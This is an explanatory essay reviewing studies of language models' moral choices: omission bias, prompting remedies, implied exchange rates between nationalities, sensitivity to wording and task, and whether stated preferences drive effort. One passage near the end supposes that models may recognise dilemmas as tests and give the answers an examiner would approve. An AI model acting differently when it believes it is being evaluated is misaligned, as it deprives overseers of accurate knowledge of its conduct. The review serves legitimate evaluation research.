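None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. Lee and colleagues also tested five other models, some more recent, and found omission bias in 6% of cases for GPT-4o, 12% for Grok 4.3, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% for DeepSeek Chat and 25% for GLM-4.6. Grok 4.3 also had an action bias of 15%. The pattern within families suggests that the strongest models would do better, but this is uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Llama 3.1 70B.

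The rates also come from dilemmas that the researchers selected as likely to bring out the bias. The first eight models averaged 30% on the selected dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample of all the usable ones. The other five averaged 17% and 7.5%.

Another weakness of OMIT is that "no" always means inaction. Cheung and colleagues found that models lean towards both "no" and inaction, and OMIT cannot separate the two. A version of the deer question that asked "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

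Answering no twice is not always a mistake. Thomson later held that a bystander should not turn a trolley from five people onto one, and nobody thinks a bystander should turn it from one person onto five. Thomson would therefore answer no both times, and OMIT's scoring would count this as bias, although a constraint on killing explains both answers. The same is true of a driver who thinks she must not order a killing but has no duty to prevent one. Lee and colleagues say that the measure does not show action or inaction to be morally better. A high score is more worrying in medicine. In their example, a model might advise going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled but advise against scheduling the same operation for the same patient.

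Lee and colleagues then tried four ways of reducing the bias by changing the instructions:

| Instruction | No both times | Yes both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a general moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Give a first answer, argue against it, then decide | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
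| Give a first answer, imagine the default reversed, then decide | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

The last instruction nearly doubled the bias, although it looks like the most direct remedy because it asks the model to do for itself what the test does. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already given a tentative "no" then rationalises it. Both harmful instructions did ask for a tentative answer first, but they also differed from the rest in other ways, so this explanation is still a guess. Thinking step by step helped most on average. It halved the omission bias, but partly by turning double refusals into double interventions, and the share of consistent answers rose by only eight percentage points. In one large exception to the averages, asking Llama 3.1 8B for a principle raised its omission bias from 49% to 90%.

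Models increasingly work in groups, and discussion can change their answers too. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares models answering dilemmas alone with models discussing them in groups of three. In dilemmas like the footbridge, where the agent harms someone directly, every model found sacrificing one person for others more acceptable after discussion. But on a separate set of questions about acting, two models shifted strongly in that direction and a third, Qwen2.5, shifted the other way. Testing a single model therefore may not predict how several copies would choose together.

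### Ten lives for one

The most widely discussed results concern whose lives models value more. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes and told them to reply only "A" or "B". From many such answers, they estimated how much each model values each outcome and calculated the implied exchange rates between lives in different countries. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, although it may deny these preferences if asked directly.

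The calculation has three steps:

1. Each outcome gets an average value and some random variation. The further apart two averages are, relative to the variation, the more often the model should choose the higher one. If the gap is one standard deviation, it should do so about 84% of the time.
2. For each country, the researchers fit a curve to the value of saving N lives: U(N) = a ln N + b. Here a measures how much the number of lives matters, and b is the value of saving one.
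3. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same value as one life in another.

If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life equals N American lives when ln N = (b for Japan − b for the United States) / a. An exchange rate of 10 therefore means that the gap between the two b values is about 2.3 times a. If the gap stays the same but the model gives half as much weight to the number of lives, a halves and ln N doubles. The exchange rate then rises from 10 to 100, although the preference for Japan is no stronger. A very high exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a weak one combined with little weight on numbers, and these would be different faults in a rescue robot.

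The method also forces the model to choose, as the Moral Machine forced its players. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests how much this matters, using the same countries and the same model, GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. Bigman and Gray found a similar pattern in people when they added the option of equal treatment.

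This is good evidence that the exchange rates do not describe a policy GPT-4o would endorse, but they could still do harm. A model that must fill the last seat on a rescue helicopter has to choose someone, and unless something makes it choose at random, even a slight preference will decide who gets the seat. If that preference decides thousands of cases the same way, people of one nationality will always be chosen last.

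The exchange rates also vary with the model's task, so a single figure makes them look too stable. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall order hardly changed, and saving a life still ranked above receiving money. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers depended most on the setting, the highest was 3.7 times the lowest. For six of seven regions of the world, Sonnet ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it was helping with a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

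A tenfold difference between two countries would remain after a shift of typical size, though a twofold difference might not. But some shifts were far larger, so an exchange rate measured in only one setting is not reliable. Asking the question without a task does not solve the problem, because Trhlik and colleagues found that this version, which earlier studies relied on, was often an outlier.

Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, looked beyond nationality to protected attributes, the characteristics covered by discrimination law, such as sex and race. They ran 50,400 trials with nine models on four dilemmas, some about protecting people and others about harming them. All nine models showed significant biases, and they report that models with openly available code and weights favoured marginalised groups more strongly. The models answered consistently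 when asked whom to protect but varied more when asked whom to harm. A company that tested its driving software only with questions about rescue could therefore miss a bias that appears when a car has to hit somebody.

### From answers to conduct

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. Researchers can partly correct for such effects by asking each question in several forms and averaging the answers, and Mazeika and colleagues reversed the order of their options. Averaging works less well when answers change with the task. If a model gives one answer in a news article and another in a school essay, the average describes neither. When Trhlik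 and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries, changing the task shifted the results significantly in 37% of their tests, while rewording alone did so in 10%.

Models may also not act on the choices they state. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first ranked each of seven models' preferences among outcomes, including saving different numbers of lives of a given nationality, religion or species. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. They then gave each model writing tasks, such as an essay or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. Other models judged the work without knowing what was at stake.

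Work done for a high-ranking outcome beat work done for a low-ranking one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models were capable of better work, since urging them to try hard improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations. Their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful.

So a model that ranks Japanese lives above American ones will not write a better essay to save them. But a rescue robot has to choose between people, which is much more like the original question than writing an essay is. Zhou and Ackerman mention other research from 2026 in which models' stated preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effect on how well they performed tasks. Their own result is strong evidence that the model is not secretly striving for the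 outcomes it ranks highly, but only weak evidence about whom it would rescue.

The models may also recognise that nothing is at stake. Trolley cases are common in textbooks and internet forums, so a model trained on such text has little reason to mistake a question about five people on a track for a real emergency. If it treats the question as a test, it may give the answer that an examiner would approve of. This would affect some studies more than others. A model could easily see that it should not rank nationalities, which might partly explain GPT-4o's unanimous "no preference". An omission bias would probably be harder to hide, because the two halves of an OMIT pair arrive in separate conversations and neither looks suspicious by itself.

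Hypothetical questions are still useful because researchers can't put people in danger to find out what a model would do, and they can easily repeat the questions thousands of times. When a model gives advice, its answer is also an action. If a doctor asks which of two patients should get a kidney and the model names one, it has done what the experiment measured, whether or not it would try to help that patient in any other way. Maier cautions that the studies of omission bias did not examine whether people follow such advice, but a hospital could remove that uncertainty by using software that acts on the model's answers automatically.

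Inconsistent answers cannot establish what a model values, but they can show that it is unfit for a job. A company choosing software for a rescue service has enough reason to reject a model that gives the kidney to whoever the form lists as patient A, even without knowing whether the model really prefers light drinkers.

The best tests put the model in a situation like the job it would do. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.2 runs an emergency command centre that has too few buses to evacuate everyone. The researchers imply wealth only through the names of the areas, such as Country Club Heights. They then add a remark that favours one area or the other, and measure how much each remark changes where the model sends the buses. A tester could study the pier case in the same way, by giving the model a lifeguard's log, two swimmers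 and the option of tossing a coin.
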